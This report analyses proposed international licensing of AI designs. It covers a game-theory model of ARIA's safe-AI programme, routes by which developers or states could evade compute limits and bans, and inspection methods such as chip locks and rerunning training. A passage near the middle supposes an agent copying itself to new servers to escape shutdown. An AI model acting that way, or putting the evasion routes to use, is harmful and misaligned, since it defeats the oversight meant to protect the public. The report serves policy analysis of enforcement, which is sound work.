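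- A player who loses to a safe rival keeps at least 99%, because the winner would share the benefits.
- If both players make the same choice, each wins half the time.

Safe designs are worth a fraction α of what unrestricted AI would be worth if nothing went wrong. The loss comes only during the first T years, when safe designs produce a share α0 of the unrestricted value. The formula is

> α = α0 × (1 − γ^T) + γ^T

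where γ is the value today of a pound received in a year's time. ARIA set γ at 1/1.0533, using the US interest rate when it wrote the thesis. For a successful programme, it assumed ten restricted years and an α0 of 16.9%. Then γ^10 is about 0.595, and

> α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66

Most of this value comes from the years after the restrictions end. The safe designs themselves contribute only about 0.07.

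The four payoffs follow from these numbers:

- Both safe: 0.994 × (0.5 × 0.663 + 0.5 × 0.657) ≈ 0.66
- Safe alone: 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08
- Unrestricted alone: 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 ≈ 0.51
- Both unrestricted: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.28

| A player's payoff | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
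| Player chooses unrestricted | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player does best by being safe if its rival is safe, and by joining the race if its rival is unrestricted. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that a stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and that both players prefer the one where they cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only stable outcome is that both defect.

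### What the model implies for a licence

The thresholds in this part are calculations from ARIA's formulas, and they are only as good as its inputs.

Cooperation is stable if a player who expects the rival to be safe does at least as well by being safe. With ARIA's inputs, this requires

> 0.989α ≥ 0.475 + 0.049α

so α has to be at least about 0.51. Below that, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Below about 0.28 it becomes a deadlock, in which both players would rather race than both be safe.

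Even at an α of 0.66, each player has to trust the other. If p is the probability that the rival complies, being safe pays only when

> 0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) ≥ 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p)

With unrounded payoffs, a country would comply only if it thought the probability that its rival would comply, p, was at least 57%. A country that thought its rival was as likely to cheat as to comply would therefore race, although it would prefer an agreement that both sides kept.

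A player needs more trust in each rival when there are more of them. If there were five rivals acting independently, and cheating by any one of them did as much damage as cheating by the single rival in the model, the player would need to be about 89% confident in each. A player that is ahead also needs more trust. If it expected to win 80% of unrestricted races instead of half, the confidence it needs in a single rival would rise from 57% to 69%.

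The length of the restrictions matters more than how well the safe designs perform.

| Restricted years (T) | Smallest α0 for stable cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0% |
| 15 | 9% |
| 20 | 23% |
| 30 | 37% |
| Permanent | 51% |

If the restrictions last less than about 13 years, cooperation is stable even if safe designs produce nothing in that time. If the restrictions never end, safe designs must produce about half of what unrestricted AI would. This second case is probably the relevant one for a permanent licensing system. Regulators might avoid this requirement by approving more capable designs as the theory improved, so that the gap in output between permitted designs and unrestricted AI gradually became small.

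Dalrymple described the goal as making AI safe to use fully within 15 years, while getting more than 5% of its unrestricted value in the meantime. By the model's formula, exactly 15 years and 5% gives an α of about 0.49, just under the threshold for cooperation, but 14 years and 5% would be enough. Dalrymple put expectations before the programme at 30 years and 3%, which gives an α of about 0.23 and leads to deadlock.

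An agent ban followed by a licence would take longer than ARIA's ten years if the safety theory were slow to develop. Suppose the ban lasted ten years and licensed designs then produced 16.9% of the unrestricted value for another ten. If AI produced nothing during the ban, α would be about 0.39, and each side would gain by defecting. But the ban would still allow chatbots, medical software and other useful AI, and cooperation would be stable only if these provided at least 27% of the unrestricted value during the first decade.

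### Where the inputs may be wrong

The 50% risk of an accident is the most doubtful input because ARIA didn't estimate it from evidence. It calls 50% "minimally confident", meaning roughly the probability closest to both possible outcomes when there is no reason to favour either. This is reasonable for an example, but a government is unlikely to give up a lead in AI because of a figure that isn't based on evidence.

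With ARIA's α of 0.66, cooperation is stable only if the players think unrestricted AI carries an accident risk of at least about 34%. At 10%, the payoffs become:

| A player's payoff | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Player chooses unrestricted | 0.89 | 0.50 |

Each player now gains by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both kept to safe designs. For cooperation to be stable over ten years, safe designs would have to produce about 78% of the value of unrestricted ones. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while ARIA hoped to make it a stag hunt. In ARIA's own model, a change in the accident risk is enough to turn one game into the other, which may explain some of the disagreement over which game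 applies. According to a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, both players may prefer racing to pausing if they think the risk is very low and value winning highly enough.

The discount rate also makes a large difference. A company whose investors want a return of 10% a year would value ARIA's safe path at an α of about 0.49, which is too low for stable cooperation. At 1%, which ARIA used in a separate test for people who care about the distant future, α is about 0.92, and cooperation is stable once the accident risk reaches about 9%. Patient governments might therefore accept a restriction that their own companies would try to escape.

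The model represents the performance gap mainly as a 5% chance of winning for a player who chooses a safe design when the rival does not. If that chance were 37% or more, each player would do best by choosing a safe design whatever the other did, so neither would need to trust the other. Better permitted designs could therefore partly replace a treaty. But the 5% is an assumption, and ARIA offers no measurements to support it.

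By comparison, the 0.6% risk from safe designs hardly affects the result. It could rise to about 24% before cooperation stopped being stable. No regulator should license a system that risky, so two rivals' willingness to accept a design is weak evidence that it is safe enough.

ARIA's model also leaves out several things that matter in practice. Each player makes one choice and can't watch the other and respond. In models where players can respond to each other, cooperation tends to be easier when victory is far off and much harder when someone could win soon. ARIA's model also treats an accident as equally likely whether one player races or both do, although two rivals in a hurry would probably take more risks. And if a safe player wins, unrestricted AI causes no accident in the model, even though the loser might still be running it.

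The model also leaves out punishment, which a ban would add. With an accident risk of 10%, a player gains about 0.23 by breaking an agreement the other keeps, which is nearly a quarter of the value of winning the race on ARIA's scale. To remove that gain, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being punished would have to be at least as large. A large fine might deter a company, but a country would probably have to fear something more serious.

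### What happened to ARIA's programme

ARIA planned to use parts of its £59 million programme to test whether certified AI could compete. As Dalrymple described it, researchers would build a controller that outperformed uncertified alternatives in simulation, to answer people who said that training a system to meet a provable specification would never be economic. Another part of the programme would involve getting an organisation to adopt a certified system, to answer people who said that nobody would use one.

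ARIA cancelled the first part in November 2025. It had planned to give one non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper, and had already funded teams to prepare proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable because many of the abilities it would develop were likely to arrive soon "by default". Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no winner.

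In 2026 ARIA also changed the second part, dropping the next round of funding for trials in areas such as energy and supply chains but letting existing projects finish. It had wanted to show companies a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chatbot. That plan relied partly on the possibility that developers would not make the most dangerous models openly available, but ARIA concluded from AI progress that they would. It has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

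Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple that spring, as ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports. In May she published a thesis that says timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient to dangerous AI, for example by securing the software that runs power grids. This can help even if developers elsewhere never accept restrictions on their designs.

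One reading of these events is that AI performance advanced faster than safety theory, roughly as Sutton's history would lead one to expect. ARIA set out to adapt leading models for verification, but companies improved the models so quickly that the project looked outdated before its main award. Powerful systems reached the public before the safer alternative was ready. The programme was meant to show that the world could wait for verified AI, but its leaders now doubt that the world will agree in time to wait.

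A more hopeful reading is that general models made the expensive part of verification cheap, so ARIA no longer needed to fund it. ARIA kept its work on specifications and proof tools and made it more ambitious. The xv6 result, which came less than a year after the cancellation, supports this reading, as does the finding that ordinary coding agents now beat specialised proof systems. In the November interview, Dalrymple expected leading AI companies to want ARIA's tools, because feedback from a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than feedback from ordinary tests.

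Both readings are probably right, since proofs became easier to produce while the prospects for an agreement got worse. Easier proofs alone may not remove the incentive to defect, which in the model depends on the share of AI's value that safe designs can provide. The AI systems that write proofs also make unrestricted agents more useful. If verified and unrestricted systems both double in value, that share (α0) stays the same, and a rival has just as much reason to defect.

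ARIA's decision is also limited evidence about the performance gap, because ARIA cancelled the award that would have paid to compare certified controllers with unrestricted ones. Its doubts about an international agreement are worth taking seriously because they come from people who had hoped for one, but they are a judgement about politics, not performance. A government that wanted to know how much a permitted design would cost its economy would still have to run the trials.

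## How unlicensed designs could return and what inspectors could detect

Some companies and governments would gain by using capability-driven designs after their rivals gave them up. They could train such a model with less computing power than the law restricts, spread the training over many small sites, start from a model that people have already downloaded, or use a kind of AI that needs few chips. They could also work in a country outside the agreement, or persuade their own government to drop the rule. Researchers at MIRI have proposed most of the checks against these routes, but as ways to enforce a limit on training rather than a licence for particular designs.

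### Better algorithms

A ceiling on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run at their draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would eventually match a run that takes 500 times as much today, or 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The wait would be

> ln 500 / ln 3 ≈ 5.7 years

The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a training run at the ceiling would use that much compute in less than four years.

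The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The study's uncertainty range was roughly twofold to sixfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relied on the study.

Newer estimates are similar or higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cost of running open models at a fixed level of performance and found that it fell about threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts that figure at 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computing. The median saving was about tenfold a year, but individual results ranged from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the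 method "quite unreliable".

The highest figure is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which averaged the trends at several levels of ability using weights the author chose. In comments on the post, the author preferred the median because outliers affect it less. The higher estimates still matter here because they measure how quickly developers catch up with an ability that already exists, which is mostly what an evader would want to do.

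Progress would presumably slow if governments restricted research. After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Rahman (2026) assumed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that efficiency would improve by 50% a year under the treaty. How long the ceiling would be useful depends heavily on the rate.

| Yearly improvement | Basis | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches today's 5 × 10^26 |
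|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Rahman's assumption under a treaty | 15 |
| 2-fold | Low end of the 2024 study | 9 |
| 3-fold | Central estimate of the 2024 study | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | High end of the 2024 study | 3.5 |
| 10-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.7 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest estimate | 1.5 |

One invention can also bring years of progress at once. The 2024 study estimates that the transformer brought a 7.2-fold saving, but later experiments suggest the saving depends on the size of the run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. By extrapolation, it was about 91 times as efficient at the scale of the first transformers in 2017. A 91-fold saving equals about four years of progress at the threefold rate.

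*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which describes those experiments, suggests that much of the measured progress came from growth in computing and not from a steady supply of new ideas. If so, a ceiling that stopped this growth would also slow the gains in efficiency. But the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is far more than any language model used in 2017, so an invention that works best in large runs could still bring large gains under it.

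The draft treaty calls for restricting research on efficiency, testing the models that developers train legally, and lowering the limits if those models improve. The tests would give some warning of gradual progress but perhaps none of a sudden advance in design like the transformer.

Lowering the limits would also get harder each time because inspectors would have to find smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training job that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 and only about 1,000 two years later. The treaty would require registration of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. At the threefold rate, that limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three to keep the same level of assurance. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers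 would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the progress might come from better training data rather than better algorithms. The treaty's whitelist covers methods of selecting and generating data, but only for runs above 10^22 FLOP. A government would probably find it harder to ban publishing a well-edited collection of text than to ban a new training method.

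### Small and scattered clusters

Sixteen H100 chips are few enough to escape registration. If each performs half of 10^15 operations a second, together they would reach the ceiling in

> 10^24 / (16 × 0.5 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 4 years

With the less precise arithmetic many developers now use, training a model slightly weaker than DeepSeek-R1 on one such cluster would take about two years. Few people would wait that long, but someone with several clusters in different buildings could finish sooner or train a larger model.

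Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips must exchange data constantly over very fast links. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and send only a compressed summary of the changes, which an ordinary internet connection can carry. The draft treaty already forbade such training by treating chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that inspectors who found one small site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a network.

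Rahman built a simulator to estimate what an evader could do with unregistered sites and home-quality internet. In the simulations, evaders could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training compute. The hardware would cost a few million dollars or less for a run at the treaty's ceiling, but billions for a 10^26 FLOP run, because the method becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows.

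The result is more reliable for smaller runs. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the treaty's ceiling, so a run at the ceiling would not go far beyond what researchers have already done. For the largest runs, Rahman had to extrapolate from experiments with up to 16 copies of a model to networks with up to 250 times as many.

In response, MIRI has amended its proposal so that registration would also apply to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Each site has to hold a model, or a large part of one, in memory, and the old rule let evaders choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. In April 2026, MIRI said the change would nearly double the cost of evasion. Rahman's full paper in May put the increase at about 50% for a model of 10^25 FLOP, with about five times as many sites, but evasion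 would still be possible.

Rahman also rated how well other measures would work.

| Measure | Against companies and individuals | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

These ratings are judgements, not test results, but the lower scores in the last column seem right. A state can choose loyal staff, hide purchases in a military budget and keep foreign inspectors out of sensitive buildings.

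Whistleblowers would also be less useful against small operations. MIRI's April summary describes a hypothetical operation with tens of thousands of sites, all visited by technicians, and someone would probably report it. In Rahman's simulations, a training run just over the treaty's limit needs only a handful of sites, which a few trusted people could maintain.

Inspections could also miss illegal clusters. The draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country. Suppose inspectors suspect 400 buildings and choose 20 at random. If ten of the buildings contain illegal clusters, the inspectors have about a 40% chance of finding at least one in a year. If only three do, the chance is about 14%. Good intelligence would improve these odds, and one discovery could expose the rest of the network.

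The treaty would also give evaders more time. A very long training run is normally a waste, because someone who starts later with better chips, better software and more money will overtake it. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

> T = 1 / (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

T is about four and a half months at today's growth rates and about two years at the slower growth that Rahman assumes under the treaty. A longer run gives the authorities more time to find it, but it also needs fewer chips, which makes it harder to find.

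*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports sceptics' view that AI computing is just distributed computing and can't be controlled without controlling all distributed computing. It also warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. The sceptics are probably right about networks, since evaders can hide the data they exchange in ordinary traffic. Their argument is less convincing for chips, because training across scattered sites is inefficient and needs more chips in total. A registry that accounted for nearly all chips would still make such training difficult.

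### Models that people have already downloaded

Capable unlicensed designs would already be in circulation when a ban began. According to Epoch AI's index of ability, the best models with downloadable weights have been an average of four months behind the best closed models, whose weights companies keep private, since January 2026.

The gap may be larger than this figure. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, so the private tests may be a better guide. Still, models ten months behind the best would be good enough to run many kinds of agent.

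No one could recall the open models already released. The weights of the top ones take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). Even a willing company could not prove that it had deleted a model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and disks, and inspectors cannot confirm that they have found them all.

Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A one-terabyte model would just fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so its owner could run it on a cluster small enough to stay unregistered even under MIRI's amended rule.

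MIRI's treaty tolerates this and focuses on preventing large modifications by limiting further training to 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s working at the rate above would reach that limit in about five months. An agent ban could not tolerate it, because a downloaded model needs only scaffolding to become an agent. Scher and colleagues also warn that new ways of prompting could make an old model perform much better without any change to its weights.

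The authorities could stop most commercial use by forbidding cloud companies to host unlicensed agents and businesses to buy their services, but they could not stop a determined person with a few chips at home. A realistic aim would be to keep unlicensed agents small and out of important systems, so banks and power companies would still need defences against them.

This might not be enough if an agent could copy itself to new servers and obtain its own computing power. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses shutting down the global internet, or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, to stop such a system. Even those measures might fail because some data centres have shielding. A ban would therefore be much easier to enforce if it started before anyone released an agent with those abilities.

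### Approaches that need few chips

A different kind of AI might need far less computing than today's neural networks. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. No one has found such a method yet, and the symbolic programs of earlier decades did not lead to general AI, so this danger is less urgent than scattered training. But such an AI could damage the agreement more, because limits on chips would no longer help.

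A partial shift of this sort has already happened. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each question, which takes more computing during use but no extra computing in training. Barnett thinks this may be manageable if dangerous uses need large clusters, because those clusters would already be monitored.

For approaches that need few chips, inspectors would have to rely on watching researchers. Article IX of the draft suggests three methods:

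- interviews with people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on nearby ones
- checks on where those people are employed
- auditors placed inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories

In the November 2025 draft, the United States and China would conduct the interviews, and a researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. Another version of the article, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the interviews to an international agency and would track researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. This tracking would be a serious intrusion on people who had broken no law, and it might encourage some to move to a country outside the agreement.

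The number of people to watch depends on what inspectors are looking for. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Watching a few hundred well-known specialists is practical and might catch a state recruiting them for a secret project, but a new approach could come from someone inspectors weren't watching.

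Interviews work best with people who are willing to talk. Scher and colleagues would therefore offer whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation, and suggest paying former AI researchers to do other work. They cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Even researchers who support a rule may break it when they are in a hurry, as a laboratory trying to clone the insulin gene did in the 1970s.

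All of this assumes that people do the research. Barnett notes that restrictions on researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the work, and that companies are racing to reach that point. An agent ban would help by making research agents illegal, but anyone with a capable downloaded model could run such an agent in private.

Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges five almost impossible to reverse. The five are better algorithms, new approaches, and the development, release or independent operation of dangerous models, all of which involve knowledge or software that people can copy. By contrast, a government can usually correct a failure to inspect a data centre.

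### States outside the agreement, exemptions and repeal

In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing to stop other countries, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The gap between leading and downloadable models suggests that catching up would take no longer now.

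The draft would deny non-members AI chips and the machines for making them. If that failed, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centres involved. The threat is only useful if other governments believe it, and Barnett acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to it. Governments would probably be even more reluctant to attack a nuclear power.

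A member could also leave the agreement, but it would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but leave these out of the draft.

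The United States and China could avoid scrutiny more easily, because a short-notice inspection needs the agreement of both, so either could block one on its own territory. Both would still use satellites and spies, and a refusal would look suspicious. The draft also allows less intrusive checks at military sites. That may be necessary to get the countries to sign, but it would weaken inspections where a government would be most likely to hide an unlicensed design.

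Rivals have accepted some inspection under earlier arms agreements, though missiles are easier to count than copies of a model. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities at short notice 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022, according to Rahman.

Exemptions could create a similar gap. Suppose the authorities let a company exceed the ceiling to train a model for drug research. If the training data included most of the internet as well as chemistry, the company could end up with a general model. The regulator would have to check the data, test what else the model could do, and keep the weights away from anyone who wanted to build an agent.

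A government could also repeal the rule. Executive Order 14110, which required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, took effect in October 2023, and a new president revoked it in January 2025. A ban on profitable products would face much stronger opposition than this reporting requirement did. Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps use their own AI systems to influence public opinion. People who rely on AI for work or companionship may oppose a ban too. A treaty is harder to abandon than an executive order, but it depends on each member keeping the domestic laws that enforce it.

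### Checking that the approved training took place

Inspectors would have an easier job with developers who applied for a licence. The inspectors would need to confirm that each developer had trained its system as it said, and that the system now running was the one they had approved.

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would compare the training code with the whitelist before any run above 10^22 FLOP. The developer would also have to submit its data and an estimate of the computing required. Inspectors could look at the data under supervision but could not take storage devices away. The developer would report any changes during the run and hand over saved copies of the partly trained model on request.

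Approving the code does not show that the developer ran it. Inspectors could check by rerunning part of the training, one of the methods the draft lists. They would start from one saved copy of the model, apply the declared code and data, and see whether they got the next saved copy. If the developer had secretly added training that rewarded the model for completing tasks, the results should not match.

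Inspectors would have to rerun only a sample of each run, because repeating all of it would take too much computing. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has tampered with ten. Rerunning 100 segments at random would give inspectors about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. Rerunning 300 would raise that to about 97%, but would take about 30% of the original computing. The regulator would also have to tolerate small differences in results between chips, but not differences large enough for a developer to hide real changes.

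Rerunning the declared training run would not reveal a problem in the approved data. If the data contained thousands of records of agents at work, the run would reproduce perfectly, and the resulting model would still be easier to turn into an agent. Interviews would help, because an engineer who prepared the data might know why someone chose it.

### What monitoring chips would reveal

After training, inspectors could watch the chips. The draft suggests cameras, resident inspectors, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Connecting the chips with slow cables is a simple control. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a company could still serve customers over slow cables but could not train.

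Low-communication training weakens this control. If developers can train over home internet connections, slow cables in a data centre may only make training less efficient. Inspectors would then need to know more about the work the chips are doing, but the owners of military or medical data might refuse to show it to them. If inspectors couldn't get enough assurance, the draft would require the chips' owner to switch them off. This is the most reliable check, but customers would lose every service that runs on those chips, including licensed systems.

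This monitoring was not meant to provide the information that enforcing an agent ban requires. Even if it shows that no one is training a model, someone could still be running an agent, because chatbots and agents can both be finished models that produce text. Barnett describes two ways to check how people use finished models. Inspectors could look for prohibited uses or verify that chips run only approved models. The second is closer to a licence because inspectors would not have to judge each use.

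### Hardware that runs only approved programs

A chip could enforce such a list itself. The process might work as follows:

1. The regulator calculates a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and software. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint.
2. The regulator signs the fingerprint with a secret key.
3. Before running anything, the chip calculates the fingerprint of the file it has received and refuses to continue without a matching signature.
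4. The chip's permission expires after a set period, and the regulator renews it only after an inspection.

The chips in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would require a proof of safety, not just a signature. Rahman describes a design for chips with expiring licences, which would suit fixed-term certificates. Scher and colleagues also suggest locks that need approval from several countries, so that no government could license its own designs alone.

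Such hardware is not ready. Scher and colleagues expect it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a state cheating in secret, and then more time to produce new chips or modify old ones. They are optimistic that governments could modify existing chips in one to two years if they already knew where the chips were. Rahman is more doubtful, saying that chips without suitable built-in software cannot be upgraded. In that case, today's chips would remain outside the system until they wore out, and evaders would have good reason to collect them.

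The fingerprint also identifies only what the chip loads. A licensed predictor would pass the check even if a program on a laptop were using its answers to act as an agent. The regulator could require the predictor to answer only approved software, but a customer could still copy the answers from that software into an unapproved program.

### Matching a certificate to a running system

A certificate covers a particular system, and inspectors need to know that it is the one in front of them. In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Ammann says that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to trust that it concerns the system in question. Suppose the operator of the backup battery obtains a certificate for a cautious controller and then installs a faster one. Checking the proof again would not reveal the swap, because the proof is still valid for the cautious controller.

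To prevent this, the certificate could include the controller's fingerprint. The machine would report the fingerprint of the program it was running, signed with a key built into the chip, and the inspector would compare it with the one in the certificate. The inspector would also have to check the battery on site. If the operator had replaced it with one that drained faster, the controller would still match the certificate, but the world model would be wrong.

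Companies may not want to show their weights to a foreign inspector, or even to their own regulator. Ammann points to two existing techniques that could help. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so a developer could publish the fingerprint of its secret weights and prove that the weights with that fingerprint pass the verifier's check. Confidential computing uses a sealed part of a chip to run a program on secret data and sign a report of what it ran. The inspector then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which would be difficult if that company was in a rival country. Ammann says both techniques still need work before they suit systems of this size.

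Inspectors would have to verify more under some licences than others. ARIA's certificate concerns the finished system, so they would only need to confirm that the controller matches the approved one and check the world model. LawZero's theorem depends on how the developer trained the predictor, and a matching fingerprint of the weights would only show that they had not changed since approval. The developer would also need to prove that the weights came from the approved data and objective, and that it had not trained several versions and kept the one customers liked best. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle cover the training, but a proof about one run would not show how many other runs there had been.

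A developer can use a certificate to prove to inspectors that a licensed system is running in one building, but no certificate can show that an unlicensed system isn't running in another.

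## Three earlier technologies in which safety reasoning fixed the permitted design

Governments and standards bodies have made permission depend on safety reasoning before. In the 1970s, American biologists could do some genetic experiments only in specially weakened bacteria, and US rules for nuclear reactors required a particular kind of physical feedback. Later, an international standard approved an encryption method whose mathematical proof of security was wrong. Scientists understood all three technologies much better than anyone understands AI now, so the problems that arose with them would probably arise with an AI licence too.

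### Weakened bacteria for genetic experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to insert it into bacteria, which copy it when they divide. Some of these scientists worried that a bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 they called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to discuss how the research could safely continue.

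In the summer of 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds much of the country's medical research, published guidelines that required stronger protection for riskier experiments. Some of this protection was physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Certain experiments also required biological protection, which meant using a host bacterium that NIH had certified as very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

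The recombinant DNA moratorium is the closest precedent for a ban followed by a whitelist, but it lasted only about two years and covered only some experiments. Nobody had to develop a new theory during it, because biologists already knew a lot about the genetics of the bacterium they were using.

The best-known certified host was χ1776, which Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama developed from a common laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli* called K-12. Curtiss disabled it so that it could not make diaminopimelic acid or one of the building blocks of DNA, and so that the bile salts in a human gut would kill it. Diaminopimelic acid is a component of the bacterium's cell wall that is scarce outside the laboratory, and a growing cell bursts without it.

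Bacteria can lose defects like these, because a random mutation sometimes repairs a damaged gene. *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, a patent that covers χ1776 and related strains, recommends deleting genes or using two mutations that disable the same function. If one cell in 10 million repairs a given mutation, and the repairs are independent, one in 100 trillion repairs both mutations. A mutation can't repair a deleted gene, though the bacterium could still pick up a working copy from another strain.

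For this class of host, NIH required that no more than one in 100 million cells preserve a cloned piece of DNA under laboratory conditions meant to represent the natural environment. An examiner could test this in an afternoon with a few flasks, because a millilitre of culture can hold a billion cells. If none of 300 million cells survived, the examiner could be 95% confident that the rate was below the limit. The same kind of test would be impractical for LawZero's predictor, because each trial would be a whole training run.

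The advisory committee judged the evidence, and the NIH director made the final decision. Curtiss sat on that committee in July 1976, and NIH funded the research it regulated. Few people understood the subject well enough to judge it, and some of them had a stake in the result. This does not show that the certification was unsound, but a panel on alignment theory would probably have the same problem, because the people best able to assess a theory would include its developers.

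χ1776 was awkward to use. It grew slowly and burst easily, because the defects that would kill it outdoors also made it fragile in a flask. Companies used it too, although the guidelines governed only research that NIH supported, according to the agency's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). A news account in Fornell's *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977) describes plans at the drug company Abbott to use χ1776 for some of its first experiments. Wiegand, a researcher there, preferred recombinant DNA to the infectious germs the company already handled, because its risks were hypothetical and the weakened host gave further protection.

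### The uncertified plasmid

The best-documented breach happened at the University of California, San Francisco, in early 1977. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, was trying to clone the insulin gene. To get the gene into a bacterium, he used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) called pBR322. The advisory committee had recommended approving pBR322, but the NIH director had not yet certified it.

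1. On 4 February, researchers in the laboratory reportedly learned that there was some confusion about the plasmid's status.
2. On 19 March, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria that contained the cloned gene. William Rutter, who headed the laboratory, had recommended this after discussing the problem with DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science.
3. On 18 April, NIH certified a different plasmid, and Ullrich used it to clone the gene again.
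4. On 23 May, the laboratory's directors announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the first attempt.
5. In early July, NIH certified pBR322.

The university's biosafety committee did not hear about the breach until months later. Stetten already knew something of it, but NIH's leadership learned of it because a reporter from the journal Science called. A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing.

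The rule made a laboratory destroy its work and repeat it with a plasmid that was technically worse than pBR322 and less safe, because the replacement's paperwork was completed first. A whitelist for AI could easily have the same effect. Under MIRI's draft treaty, developers would have to keep using the listed training methods until the United States and China agreed to add a safer one. Fast provisional approval for methods that experts have already recommended would help.

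The breach also shows that certification can do little without honest reporting. Everyone involved knew the rules, NIH paid for the research, and a university committee was supposed to oversee it, but none of this exposed the breach quickly. An AI company would have much more money at stake than Rutter's laboratory, and it could keep a copy of the weights it claimed to have destroyed.

### Why NIH relaxed the rules

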